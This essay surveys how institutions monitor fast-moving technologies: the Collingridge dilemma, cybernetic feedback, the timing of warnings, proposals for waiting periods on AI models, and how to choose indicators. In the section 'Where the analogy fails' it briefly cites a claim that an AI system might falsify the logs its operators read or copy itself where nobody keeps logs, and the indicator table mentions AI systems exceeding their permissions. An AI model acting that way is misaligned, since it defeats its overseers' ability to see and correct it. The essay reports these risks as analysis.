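# Institutions for monitoring where a fast-moving technology is heading

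## What it means to monitor a technology, and why timing is hard

A monitoring body observes a technology and tells people who can act where it is heading. Examples include drug-safety offices that collect reports of suspected side effects and stations that detect underground nuclear tests. An example in artificial intelligence (AI) is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests what new models can do.

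Monitoring differs from one-off forecasting mainly in that it is repeated. A study on the future of gene editing gives a forecast made on a single date, which then becomes outdated. A monitoring body measures the same things month after month, so its readers learn how fast something is changing as well as where it stands. It still has to forecast, since any warning is a claim about what comes next, but it uses each new measurement to correct the last forecast.

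Regulators make rules and punish those who break them. A monitoring body may have no such powers, though some organisations do both jobs. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on the safety of complex systems, divides active protection into four steps, all of which must happen before the loss occurs: detecting a hazardous condition, measuring it, interpreting the measurement and responding. Monitoring covers the first three, and somebody else is usually responsible for the response.

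Some protection needs no monitoring. On old railways, if the cable that held up a signal arm broke, a weight dropped the arm to "stop". *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on system safety, treats monitoring as one safeguard among several, alongside replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one and removing needless complexity. But a designer can build in such protection only against a hazard that somebody has already identified, and the hazards of a new technology are often still unidentified.

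### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave this difficulty its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted suburbs and smog by looking at a motor car, and by the time governments could measure both, millions of people lived where they could get to work only by car.

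In Collingridge's dilemma, people trying to control a technology at first know too little about it and later have too little power over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the loss of power to users and institutions that adjust their behaviour to the technology, and to groups with an interest in its survival that obstruct control. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* treats the dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology changes faster than law. The two overlap, but Collingridge's argument does not depend on speed, because a technology that spreads over fifty years can become just as hard to remove if its harms show late.

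As a technology matures, knowledge of its effects grows while the freedom to change course shrinks. A society can act well only in the interval, if there is one, when it knows enough and can still do something. Monitoring widens that interval by providing the knowledge earlier, but it doesn't keep the freedom from shrinking. A country that has let its options close may be unable to use even excellent warnings from its monitoring body. Collingridge knew that monitoring had this limit. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that readers often reduce his remedy to a continual search for error plus a preference for technologies that are easy to correct. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, limit entrenchment, make experts less dogmatic and choose systems whose performance suffers little from mistakes. On this view, many small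 power stations leave more room for a change of mind than a few enormous ones.

There is some doubt about the knowledge half too. Genus and Stirling report that advocates of "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy, distrust early warnings based on risk assessment and would rather have experts explore several diverging futures. How much this matters depends on how much a decision-maker has to know. Genus and Stirling suggest that if the aim is to avoid big mistakes, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough, even without the details of the new technology. A monitoring body would then only need to recognise early that a technology resembles others that went wrong, rather than predict its whole course.

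### The feedback loop

A feedback loop uses a system's observed behaviour to correct that behaviour. The usual example is a ship's helmsman. Cybernetics, the study of regulation through feedback, takes its name from the steering of ships, according to Wikipedia's *Cybernetics*.

Suppose the captain has ordered a heading of 90 degrees, due east, and the compass reads 97. The compass is the sensor. The helmsman compares its reading with the goal, finds an error of seven degrees, and decides how far to turn the wheel. The rudder pushes the bow to port, the compass then reads 95, and the cycle starts again. A ship responds slowly, so an experienced helmsman eases the rudder before the compass reaches 90, because waiting until then would let the ship swing past its heading.

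The novice lacks a picture of how the ship behaves. Leveson calls this a process model, and it is one of her four conditions for control, along with a goal, a means of acting and a means of observing the process (observability). She argues that many accidents happen because the controller's model no longer matches the real process. One of her examples of misleading feedback is the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, where an indicator showed whether a valve had power and operators took it to mean that the valve had moved.

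A monitoring body tracks where a technology is heading and helps compare that with where it is meant to go, but somebody else has to choose the goal and act to change the technology's direction.

### Load, lag, gain and lead

The political scientist Karl Deutsch carried the helmsman over to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963), pointing out that the word "government" itself comes from a Greek root for the steersman's art. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes his scheme at length. A government steers, for Deutsch, when information about the actual results of its last steps guides its next ones. Whether it reaches a moving target depends on four quantities:

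- Load is the extent and speed of the target's movement. A health ministry has a heavier load when cases of an infection double every week than when they double every year.
- Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and carrying out the matching step. If a city learns in March that a bridge is cracking and closes it in June, the lag is three months.
- Gain is the amount of actual change that each step produces. Recalling a faulty car has a higher gain than writing to its owners.
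- Lead is how far beyond the latest signal the government can accurately predict the target's position. Birth records tell an education ministry roughly how many children will start school some years later.

The chance of success falls as load and lag rise, and it improves with lead. Gain helps only up to a point. In engineering, as American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* explains, gain is the amount of correction applied to an error of a given size, and a large correction combined with a delay makes a system swing back and forth. This happens when someone turns a slow shower to full heat, waits, and then has to jump out of the way. A drastic law passed in response to the conditions of three years ago can cause the same problem, because it may push hard for a change that is no longer needed.

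To assess lag in any government, Deutsch asked how long policymakers take to become aware of a new situation, how much longer they take to decide, and how much delay consultation adds. He also asked how long officials and citizens need to change their habits once orders arrive, and whether information travels faster when it comes from the top than when a particular social or occupational group accepts it first. For a new technology, the full response lag is longer than the one Deutsch described, because it begins with a change in the world that nobody has measured yet and ends only when the action takes effect. The length of that lag determines how early a warning must come.

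A monitoring body can shorten the lag and lengthen the lead. Deutsch listed intelligence organisations and planning boards among the means governments use to try to improve their lead. A monitoring body has little influence on load, which the technology determines, or on gain, which depends on the powers of whoever acts. The scheme works better as a checklist than as a predictive theory. Powell wanted to base a computer model of the US Congress on it, but the paper contains only a diagram and a list of variables, with no estimates for any of them.

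### Enough responses, at the right level

Speed is not the only thing that limits a helmsman. With a rudder that had just two positions, even a very quick one would steer badly. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) proves the general point with a table. Each row is a disturbance that the world may produce, each column is a response open to the regulator, and each cell holds the outcome of that pair. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a regulator who always responds in the same way gets a different result from every disturbance. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator then cannot bring the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. Holding the outcome constant would take nine responses. If V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the result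 reads:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby named this the law of requisite variety. In its popular form, the law is that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. In Ashby's own example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in lighting and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives.

The popular form of the law of requisite variety holds only when every disturbance would make a difference if left alone, and often the surroundings absorb some of them. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still copes with a complicated environment. Societies can also let many disturbances resolve on their own.

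The part of Ashby's result that matters most for monitoring is that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a ship's engine telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together they carry a little over six bits a second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. That rate limits how much disturbance from gusts, traffic and shoals the bridge can fully counter. Similarly, if a monitoring body publishes only a green, amber or red level, people who rely on that level alone can match at most three different responses to events, whatever powers they hold.

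Ashby went further and claimed that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was no more than one man's, though he left the claim for future testing. If he was even roughly right, an office at the top cannot regulate a large industry alone, so the work has to be spread across several levels.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, each level of a hierarchy constrains the level below through laws, standards and procedures, and receives feedback from it through incident reports, audits and test results. In American aviation, for instance, the hierarchy runs from legislatures to regulatory agencies, then to company managers, and then to the engineers and crews who work with the aircraft.

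Every link takes time. Standards can take years to write, so they may lag behind the technology they cover. Levels and units also modernise at different rates. In 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. Measurements also have delays. A water utility can check residual chlorine quickly, while laboratory analysis of a sample takes longer but is more accurate, and Leveson sees a use for both.

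Leveson's usual answer to delay is to hand responsibility down to people who get the information sooner. This is risky if the handover is handled poorly. The official reports on the loss of two Mars spacecraft and a Milstar military satellite all partly blamed a badly managed move from close to looser oversight. Delegation works only if somebody above still checks the results. A 2026 essay by a former AISI risk modeller, which borrows the title of Leveson's book, describes a dilemma for AI. Leveson would rather have company managers take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in when they will not or cannot, but government is the slowest part of the structure and AI is moving fast.

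### Steering the long-term future

Writers on the long-term future use "steering" to mean much more than keeping an industry safe. In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe a history in which physics, biological evolution and early culture each produced the next force without foresight. They use "deliberate steering" to mean acting on large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. Humans already do a little of this. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's examples include the drafting of the US constitution and the campaign to abolish slavery, and they note that all such projects had important consequences that nobody expected.

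Their "Choice Transition" is a shift after which deliberate steering has enough influence to decide which new forces emerge. They think it is very likely to happen at some point, but allow that foresight may never catch up with a world that keeps growing more complex. They think many people with different preferences could bring it about without a single ruler, if they were good enough at anticipating problems and coordinating. They do not assume the shift would be good, and they quote C. S. Lewis's fear that a generation able to shape its descendants would hold power over everyone who came later. The essay is conceptual and contains no measurements. It is most useful here for its explanation that people steer so poorly today because they understand long-run effects badly, give them low priority and struggle to act together. Monitoring can help with understanding, but it does not by itself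 make people care more about the long run or resolve disputes between states.

### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a ship, which has one person at the wheel and a heading fixed by the captain, a society has many people steering, and they disagree about the destination. Deutsch observed that a slow change in culture, or in the membership of a political elite, can also alter a government's goal. Genus and Stirling consider the word "control" as problematic as it is helpful to Collingridge's purposes, which included giving a say to people whom established interests shut out. These problems directly affect the comparison step, because a monitoring body can report position and speed on its own authority but cannot calculate an error without a goal. If it supplies a goal without saying so, it has made a political choice.

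Safety is an easier case than steering in general, because people who want a technology to go in different directions may still agree on which dangers to avoid. Leveson's structure requires only constraints, such as a temperature limit in a chemical reactor. The 2026 essay likewise argues that a safety controller for AI has to keep what happens within bounds, not dictate it. Even so, somebody must decide how much benefit to give up for safety, and measurements cannot settle that question.

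Monitoring is also hard because people react to it. Leveson cites work on power plants in which people adapted to attempted safety improvements in ways that nobody had predicted, cancelling the benefit. A company that knows which quantity an agency tracks can improve that quantity and little else, or lobby the agency to track something different. The 2026 essay adds that an AI system may interfere with its overseers by falsifying the logs that its operator reads or by copying itself to places where no one keeps logs. Ashby's proof assumes that a regulator sees each disturbance before choosing a response. If someone hides the disturbance, the regulator cannot make up for the missing information by having more responses available.

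## Working out how early a warning must come

The timing of a warning depends on the response lag and on how fast the danger grows. Take a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, as infections do early in an epidemic, and call its doubling time T. Let D be the level at which harm begins and L the response lag. While people measure, decide and implement, the quantity doubles L/T times. If the response is to take effect before the quantity reaches D, the alarm has to sound no later than at this level:

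alarm level = D × 2^(−L/T)

Suppose the lag is 12 months. If the quantity doubles every 8 months, it doubles one and a half times during the lag, and the warning must come at 35% of D. If it doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times, and the warning must come at 12.5% of D, when most people will still see nothing wrong.

If T falls and nobody notices, the response can come too late. Suppose the lag is 12 months and a monitoring body sets its alarm at 35% of D because the doubling time is 8 months. If the doubling time then falls to 4 months, the quantity grows from 35% of D to D in only six months. The response arrives six months after that, when the quantity is 2.8 times D. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives doubling times for AI capabilities of 7 months in software development and 5 months in cybersecurity. With the same 12-month lag,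 the alarm would be set at about 30% of D for software development and 19% for cybersecurity.

Twelve months is a quick response for a legislature. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and the law entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later, with most of its duties applying later still. For a lag of 40 months, the alarm level is 3% of D when T is 8 months and 0.1% of D when T is 4 months. Authorities with existing powers can move much faster. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. So the same danger can need a much earlier warning if the response requires a new law than if an agency can already issue an order.

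The formula depends on D, which usually nobody knows. If experts put it anywhere between 100 and 400 units, a cautious body works from 100, which sets the alarm two doublings earlier than 400 would. The formula also assumes that growth is steady during the lag. If the doubling time T falls from 8 months to 4 halfway through a 12-month lag, the alarm should have been set at 21% of D instead of 35%.

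### Measurement error and the gap between reports

So far the calculation has assumed exact readings taken continuously. Real readings may be too low. If the true value can be up to *m* times the reading, the alarm has to sound at a reading *m* times lower. Readings also come at intervals. The worst case is a reading just under the alarm level, because growth then continues unseen until the next one. With R for the time between readings, the alarm level becomes:

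alarm level = D × 2^(−(L + R)/T) ÷ m

A yearly report on something that doubles every 4 months can be too low by a factor of 8 by the time the next report appears. The table gives the alarm level as a share of D, assuming a 12-month lag and exact readings.

| Time between readings | T = 8 months | T = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 35% | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 32% | 10.5% |
| 3 months | 27% | 7.4% |
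| 12 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |

If the readings may also be too low by a factor of two, every figure halves. An alarm level of 0.8% of D may be too small to measure, and a body that sounded an alarm at that level would often be warning of growth that was about to stop by itself.

The formula adds L and R, so cutting a month from the reporting interval helps as much as cutting a month from the response. A body that switches from yearly to quarterly readings gains nine months, and it can usually do so without a parliament having to work faster.

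The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. Gaps of five to nine years are tolerable for tracking the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which is central to the IPCC's work and rises by a little over half a percent a year, or about 4% in seven years. A quantity that doubled every 4 months would grow about two-million-fold in that time. Even in climate science, some researchers found the gaps too long, and since 2023 Piers Forster and colleagues have published a yearly update of the main indicators.

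The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. A quantity that doubles every 4 months grows more than ninefold in those 13 months. The panel added two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because it judged that the field changes too quickly for one publication a year. That cut the longest gap to under nine months, in which such a quantity still grows more than fourfold. Such a report is also out of date on the day it appears, because its writers must stop taking in new evidence weeks or months earlier, and that delay counts as part of L.

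### Why late correction overshoots

An alarm helps people prepare for a single decision. Other policies need constant adjustment, as when a central bank raises and lowers interest rates to keep inflation near a target. Starting early does not make up for old information in those cases.

A toy model shows why. Let x be the gap between where a quantity stands and where people want it. Left alone, the gap grows at rate a, which is 0.69 divided by the doubling time. An authority pushes back with strength k, in proportion to the gap, but it works from a reading that is d months old:

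x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − d)

The delay causes the same swings as in the slow shower, because the authority keeps tightening for d months after the gap has closed. If each swing is bigger than the last, the correction has itself become a problem.

The correction must at least outweigh the growth, so k has to be larger than a. There is an upper limit too, at the strength where the swings neither die out nor grow and x moves in an even wave. Say the wave turns through ω radians a month. The correction then trails the gap by an angle φ = ωd. Any late wave of this kind is the sum of a part in step with the gap and a part a quarter of a cycle behind it. The part in step has size k cos φ and must cancel the growth exactly, so k cos φ = a. The other part, k sin φ, keeps the wave turning, so k sin φ = ω. Dividing the two equations gives tan φ = ω/a. Since ω is φ/d, this means:

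a × d = φ / tan φ

For any angle between zero and a quarter-turn, the tangent is larger than the angle, so the right-hand side is below 1. The strengths that work lie between k = a and k = a/cos φ. As a × d approaches 1, φ shrinks to zero and the two ends of that range meet. Beyond that point no correction works, because it is either too weak to stop the growth or strong enough to set off growing swings. N. D. Hayes proved the general result in 1950, and Silva, Datta and Bhattacharyya derive the same limit in the control textbook *PID Controllers for Time-Delay Systems* (2005).

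The delay must stay below 1.44 times the doubling time, which is 11.5 months for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.8 months for a doubling time of 4. The range of corrections that work becomes narrow well before the delay reaches that limit. With a 4-month doubling time and a 3-month delay, any correction between 1 and 2.4 times the growth rate will stabilize the system. With a 5-month delay, the range is only 1 to 1.23 times the growth rate, and few governments could set the strength of a policy that precisely.

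### What prediction can add

An authority can cope with a longer delay if it also watches the trend. In the textbook by Silva and colleagues, a controller that responds to the rate of change as well as the gap can cope with a delay of up to twice the basic limit, or 11.5 months for a 4-month doubling time. A controller with a perfect model of the process could in principle cope with any delay. It would take the last reading, add the growth since then, subtract the effect of its own recent actions and respond to the result, which is what Deutsch meant by lead.

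Errors in the prediction grow as fast as the quantity does. If the quantity doubles every 4 months, an error equal to 5% of the starting value grows over a 12-month delay to 40% of that value. The prediction also does not include the effect of any shock that came after the last reading.

No real society follows this equation. Parliaments often pass nothing for years and then one large law, rather than responding in proportion to the gap. Growth slows when money or customers run out. Companies change their plans as soon as they expect a rule, and some hurry to finish before it arrives. The equation also lets x fall as easily as it rises, but nobody can take back a published discovery. The 5.8 months is therefore not a deadline for any real legislature. The tolerable delay still shrinks in step with the doubling time, though, so an institution that once steered well can start to overshoot without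 having become any slower.

The limit applies to continual steering. An authority that is too slow to fine-tune a process can still halt it with a single decision, however long its delay, if the warning comes early enough. It can also try to slow the process until its own delays matter less. Nuclear reactors depend on their reactions being naturally slowed in this way.

### The reactor's late neutrons

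In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three new neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. Power holds steady when each fission leads on average to exactly one more. Nearly all the new neutrons are "prompt", meaning they appear at once, and in a water-cooled reactor they cause the next fission about a ten-thousandth of a second later. If all neutrons were prompt and each generation of fissions were 0.1% larger than the one before, power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, take a few seconds to drop into the core.

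For the usual fuel, uranium-235, about 0.65% of the neutrons come late, released when fragments of the split nuclei decay, on average some 13 seconds after the fission. They raise the average time between neutron generations from a ten-thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth. With the same 0.1% excess, power now takes about a minute to rise by a factor of 2.7. Lamarsh and Baratta work through this comparison in their textbook *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*. If the rods take three seconds to drop, the alarm formula allows the alarm to sound when power is at about 95% of the dangerous level. With prompt neutrons alone, it would have to sound at a ten-trillionth of that level.

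So few neutrons can control the speed of the reaction only because the prompt neutrons are not quite enough to keep it going, so each generation also depends on the delayed ones. If the excess rises above about 0.65%, the prompt neutrons are enough, and the reaction grows too fast for the control rods to stop it. That happened at Chernobyl in 1986, where the rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

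Delay in the growing process thus makes it easier to control, while delay in the correction makes it harder.

### A waiting period for new AI models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a delay of this kind in AI development. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit, and rules for pacing the most advanced models.

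The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human involvement. Amodei sees a range of activities here, starting with AI writing code that filters data, which companies have used it to do for years. At the far end, models would build their successors without any human understanding of the process, which he thinks AI cannot do yet but may soon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage where Amodei draws a line between these extremes. Under his proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei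 calls this an experiment, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said the delay could grow over time.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The wait is more like the late neutrons, because it lengthens each generation and removes nothing, whereas a control rod removes neutrons. If a new model appeared every four months, each twice as capable as the last, and all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the doubling time to about four and a half months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch it to six or seven months and raise the toy model's limit on delay from 5.8 months to between 8.7 and 10.

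But Gould and Bostock point out that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They tested the proposal in a simulation, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, of how quickly AI might automate its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in his September essay.

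Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gives similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays them by about 2 and 4 weeks. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Both analyses use the project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. However, the reason the effect is so small doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. It holds wherever the older model is nearly as useful for research as the new one, and it would weaken if a single new model were a large jump.

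The mathematician Olle Häggström did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He allowed for six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop. With 60-day waits, the same calculation gives 360 days, nearly three times what Gould and Bostock found. The difference is a fair measure of how much it matters that research continues during the waits.

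Other critics accept the idea but want to change its terms. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, would start the waiting period only when the developer releases the model to the public. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) summarises Patel's argument that a company that fears what users might do with a model should certainly not let it build the next one, which is the riskier use. But a public release also gives the model to people who mean harm, and the company cannot undo that if a problem emerges during the wait.

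Nobody outside Anthropic can check that the company observes the 14-day wait, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post on Tech Trenches. The wait exempts safety and security research, and the company decides which work qualifies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, describes a scheme that would partly address this. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, which would start at 10 and might rise to 90. The filing would establish when the wait began, but someone would still need access to the company's records to see whether staff used the model early.

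annawang's version also makes the wait a guaranteed lead time for whoever does the testing. Its length should then follow from how long the tests take and how long somebody needs to act on the results. annawang expects the wait to have to grow, since more capable models have faults that take longer to show, such as those that emerge only over long tasks or when many copies work together. A 14-day wait is of little use as lead time if the tests that matter take a month.

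The sharpest disagreement is over whether slowing down is enough. Lifland wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time for a deal with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Tech Trenches has the opposite worry, that a new company would bear the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi)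 finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that in time. The complaint is fair, because a waiting period of any length gains time but doesn't reveal when the danger level is near.

### Losing the ability to act

A warning must also come while the government can still respond. A government may lose that power well before the harm occurs, and a warning that comes after that is useless however long before D it arrives. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, examines this danger in *The Closing Window* (2026). He assumes that governments may one day want to restrain AI and asks what could have made that impossible by then.

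Barnett's test case is a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. He lists 15 ways to lose that option, in four groups: states lose track of the chips, training no longer needs large amounts of computing, somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. He considers company lobbying and a refusal to accept foreign inspectors reversible, but rates building a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He includes in that category any model that could automate the research leading to a dangerous successor.

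A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Enforcing restraint would then require monitoring every small cluster of chips that could run the model.

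A limit on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one of them after about eight years or a little over two. Consumer chips are weaker, so training on a single consumer chip would become possible somewhat later, but Barnett thinks control through computing would probably have become infeasible by then. The estimates are too far apart to date this deadline precisely.

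Barnett also doesn't claim to know where the points of no return lie. Nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, or measure whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, so there is no value of D to put into the alarm formula. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open instead of waiting for clearer signals. He recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China.

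The advice to "act early" does not set a date, and on its own it could justify almost any restriction at any time. Barnett answers that his proposed steps impose little burden and do not halt AI development. Some would impose more than he allows. For example, he would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing from large data centres, which they may consider a significant burden. Fist and colleagues reach a similar position, though they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They warn that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation now, so they recommend measures that are cheap, or useful in their own right, even if the danger never appears.

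Barnett's ratings also help show which warnings are most urgent. A government that learns late about company lobbying can still push back. But he wants governments to know about a system able to automate AI research before the developer builds it, so tests on the finished model would come too late.

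## Choosing what to watch

An indicator is a quantity or event that people track to learn about a risk they cannot measure directly. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs. If tests on a finished AI model come too late, a monitoring body has to infer the danger from something that changes earlier, such as the developer's spending on chips.

### From cause to harm

Harm from a technology usually comes at the end of a series of steps. Somebody spends money on equipment and uses it to develop a capability. Other people gain access to that capability, and some of them use it. Use leads to incidents, and some incidents cause damage. A monitoring body can measure something at every step.

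The table gives one indicator from AI and one from biotechnology for each link. The first three biotechnology entries draw on *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), a survey of emerging issues in the engineering of living things. The lead times are rough judgements of the time between a change in the indicator and serious damage.

| Link | Indicator | Usual lead time | Main weakness |
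|---|---|---|---|
| Money and equipment (AI) | Electrical capacity of data centres under construction | 1 to 3 years | The same chips serve harmless and dangerous purposes |
| Money and equipment (biotechnology) | Grants and donations for a line of research | 5 to 10 years or more | Private donors may disclose little, and most projects lead to no harm |
| Capability (AI) | Difficulty of the tasks that models complete in tests | Months to 2 years | Success in a test may not carry over to real conditions |
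| Capability (biotechnology) | Share of newly designed proteins that work as intended | 2 to 10 years | The same skill yields medicines and toxins |
| Access (AI) | Months until a freely downloadable model matches the best private one | Months to a year | Counts people who could do harm, not people who want to |
| Access (biotechnology) | Number of "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers | 1 to 5 years | The customers' purposes stay unknown |
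| Use (AI) | Accounts that developers close for attempted crime | Weeks to months | Covers only the misuse that developers catch and disclose |
| Use (biotechnology) | Orders for dangerous DNA that suppliers refuse | Weeks to months | Misses suppliers that do not check orders |
| Incidents (AI) | Cases of AI systems exceeding their permissions without serious harm | Days to months | Companies may keep them quiet |
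| Incidents (biotechnology) | Infections that staff catch in laboratories | Days to weeks | Staff may not notice or report them |
| Damage (AI) | Money lost to fraud committed with AI | None | Victims often cannot tell whether the criminal used AI |
| Damage (biotechnology) | Illness and deaths in an outbreak | None | Its origin may stay in dispute for years |

METR, a group that tests AI models, uses a well-known measure of AI capability called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

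Gene editing shows how much warning the early links can give. In early 2013 several laboratories reported using CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, in human cells. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported that it had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Anyone who tracked the capability had nearly six years' notice, and anyone who waited for the first embryo experiments had about three and a half. But thousands of laboratories used CRISPR in those years and almost none tried to produce a child, so the spread of the method did little to show who would do it or when.

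To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that a change at each link has an even chance of causing a change at the next. Half of incidents would then lead to damage, as would one in 16 new capabilities and one in 32 rises in spending. A body that sounded the alarm at every rise in spending would be wrong 31 times out of 32, while one that waited for incidents would be right half the time but might have only days to act. *Part 2. Pre-Incident Indicators*, a US Defense Department course on terrorism, lists stolen equipment, rehearsals and surveillance of the victim among the signs of a particular attack. These signs normally give the shortest warning.

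The Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), an association of insurance mathematicians, rates each indicator separately on how early it changes and on its "diagnosticity", meaning how well it predicts one particular future. An indicator gets the top mark for timing if it changes more than six months ahead. Six months' warning may be enough for an insurer, but it is far too short for a country that needs 40 months to pass a law. The Society also suggests combining several mildly diagnostic indicators, which helps only if they are independent. When an AI company expands, its chip orders, building permits and electricity contracts rise together, so tracking all three adds little to tracking one.

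### Whether the readings can reveal the danger

Even an early and accurate indicator of capability can be incomplete, because danger also depends on safeguards. Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its hidden state from measurements taken over time.

Let c be a capability, such as attackers' skill at breaking into computer networks with AI, and let s be the strength of the safeguards, on the same scale. Each year c grows at rate a and s at rate b. A body that measures only c will record c, (1 + a)c, (1 + a)²c and so on. These readings don't depend on s, so however many years the body collects them, it can't tell from them whether the safeguards are strong or absent.

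Now suppose the body measures the gap, g = c − s. One reading is not enough. A gap of 20 could mean that c is 80 and s is 60, or that c is 30 and s is 10. A year later, though, the gap is (1 + a)c − (1 + b)s, which gives a second equation for the same two unknowns. Multiplying the first reading, g₀, by 1 + b and subtracting the result from the second reading, g₁, removes s and leaves:

c = (g₁ − (1 + b)g₀) / (a − b)

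The level of safeguards is then s = c − g₀. If capability grows by 100% a year and safeguards by 50%, a second reading of 70 gives c = (70 − 30)/0.5 = 80 and s = 60. A second reading of 45 would have given c = 30 and s = 10.

The method fails if a equals b, because the formula then divides by zero. If both grow by 100% a year, the gap goes from 20 to 40 whether the pair started at 80 and 60 or at 30 and 10, and every later reading will also be the same in both cases. The method also works badly if a and b are close. An error of 5 in the second reading shifts the answer for c by 10 when the growth rates are 50 percentage points apart, but by 100 when they are only 5 points apart. If a and b are unknown, four exact yearly readings are enough in principle to find a, b, c and s. Real readings contain errors and growth rates change, so few institutions could rely on this.

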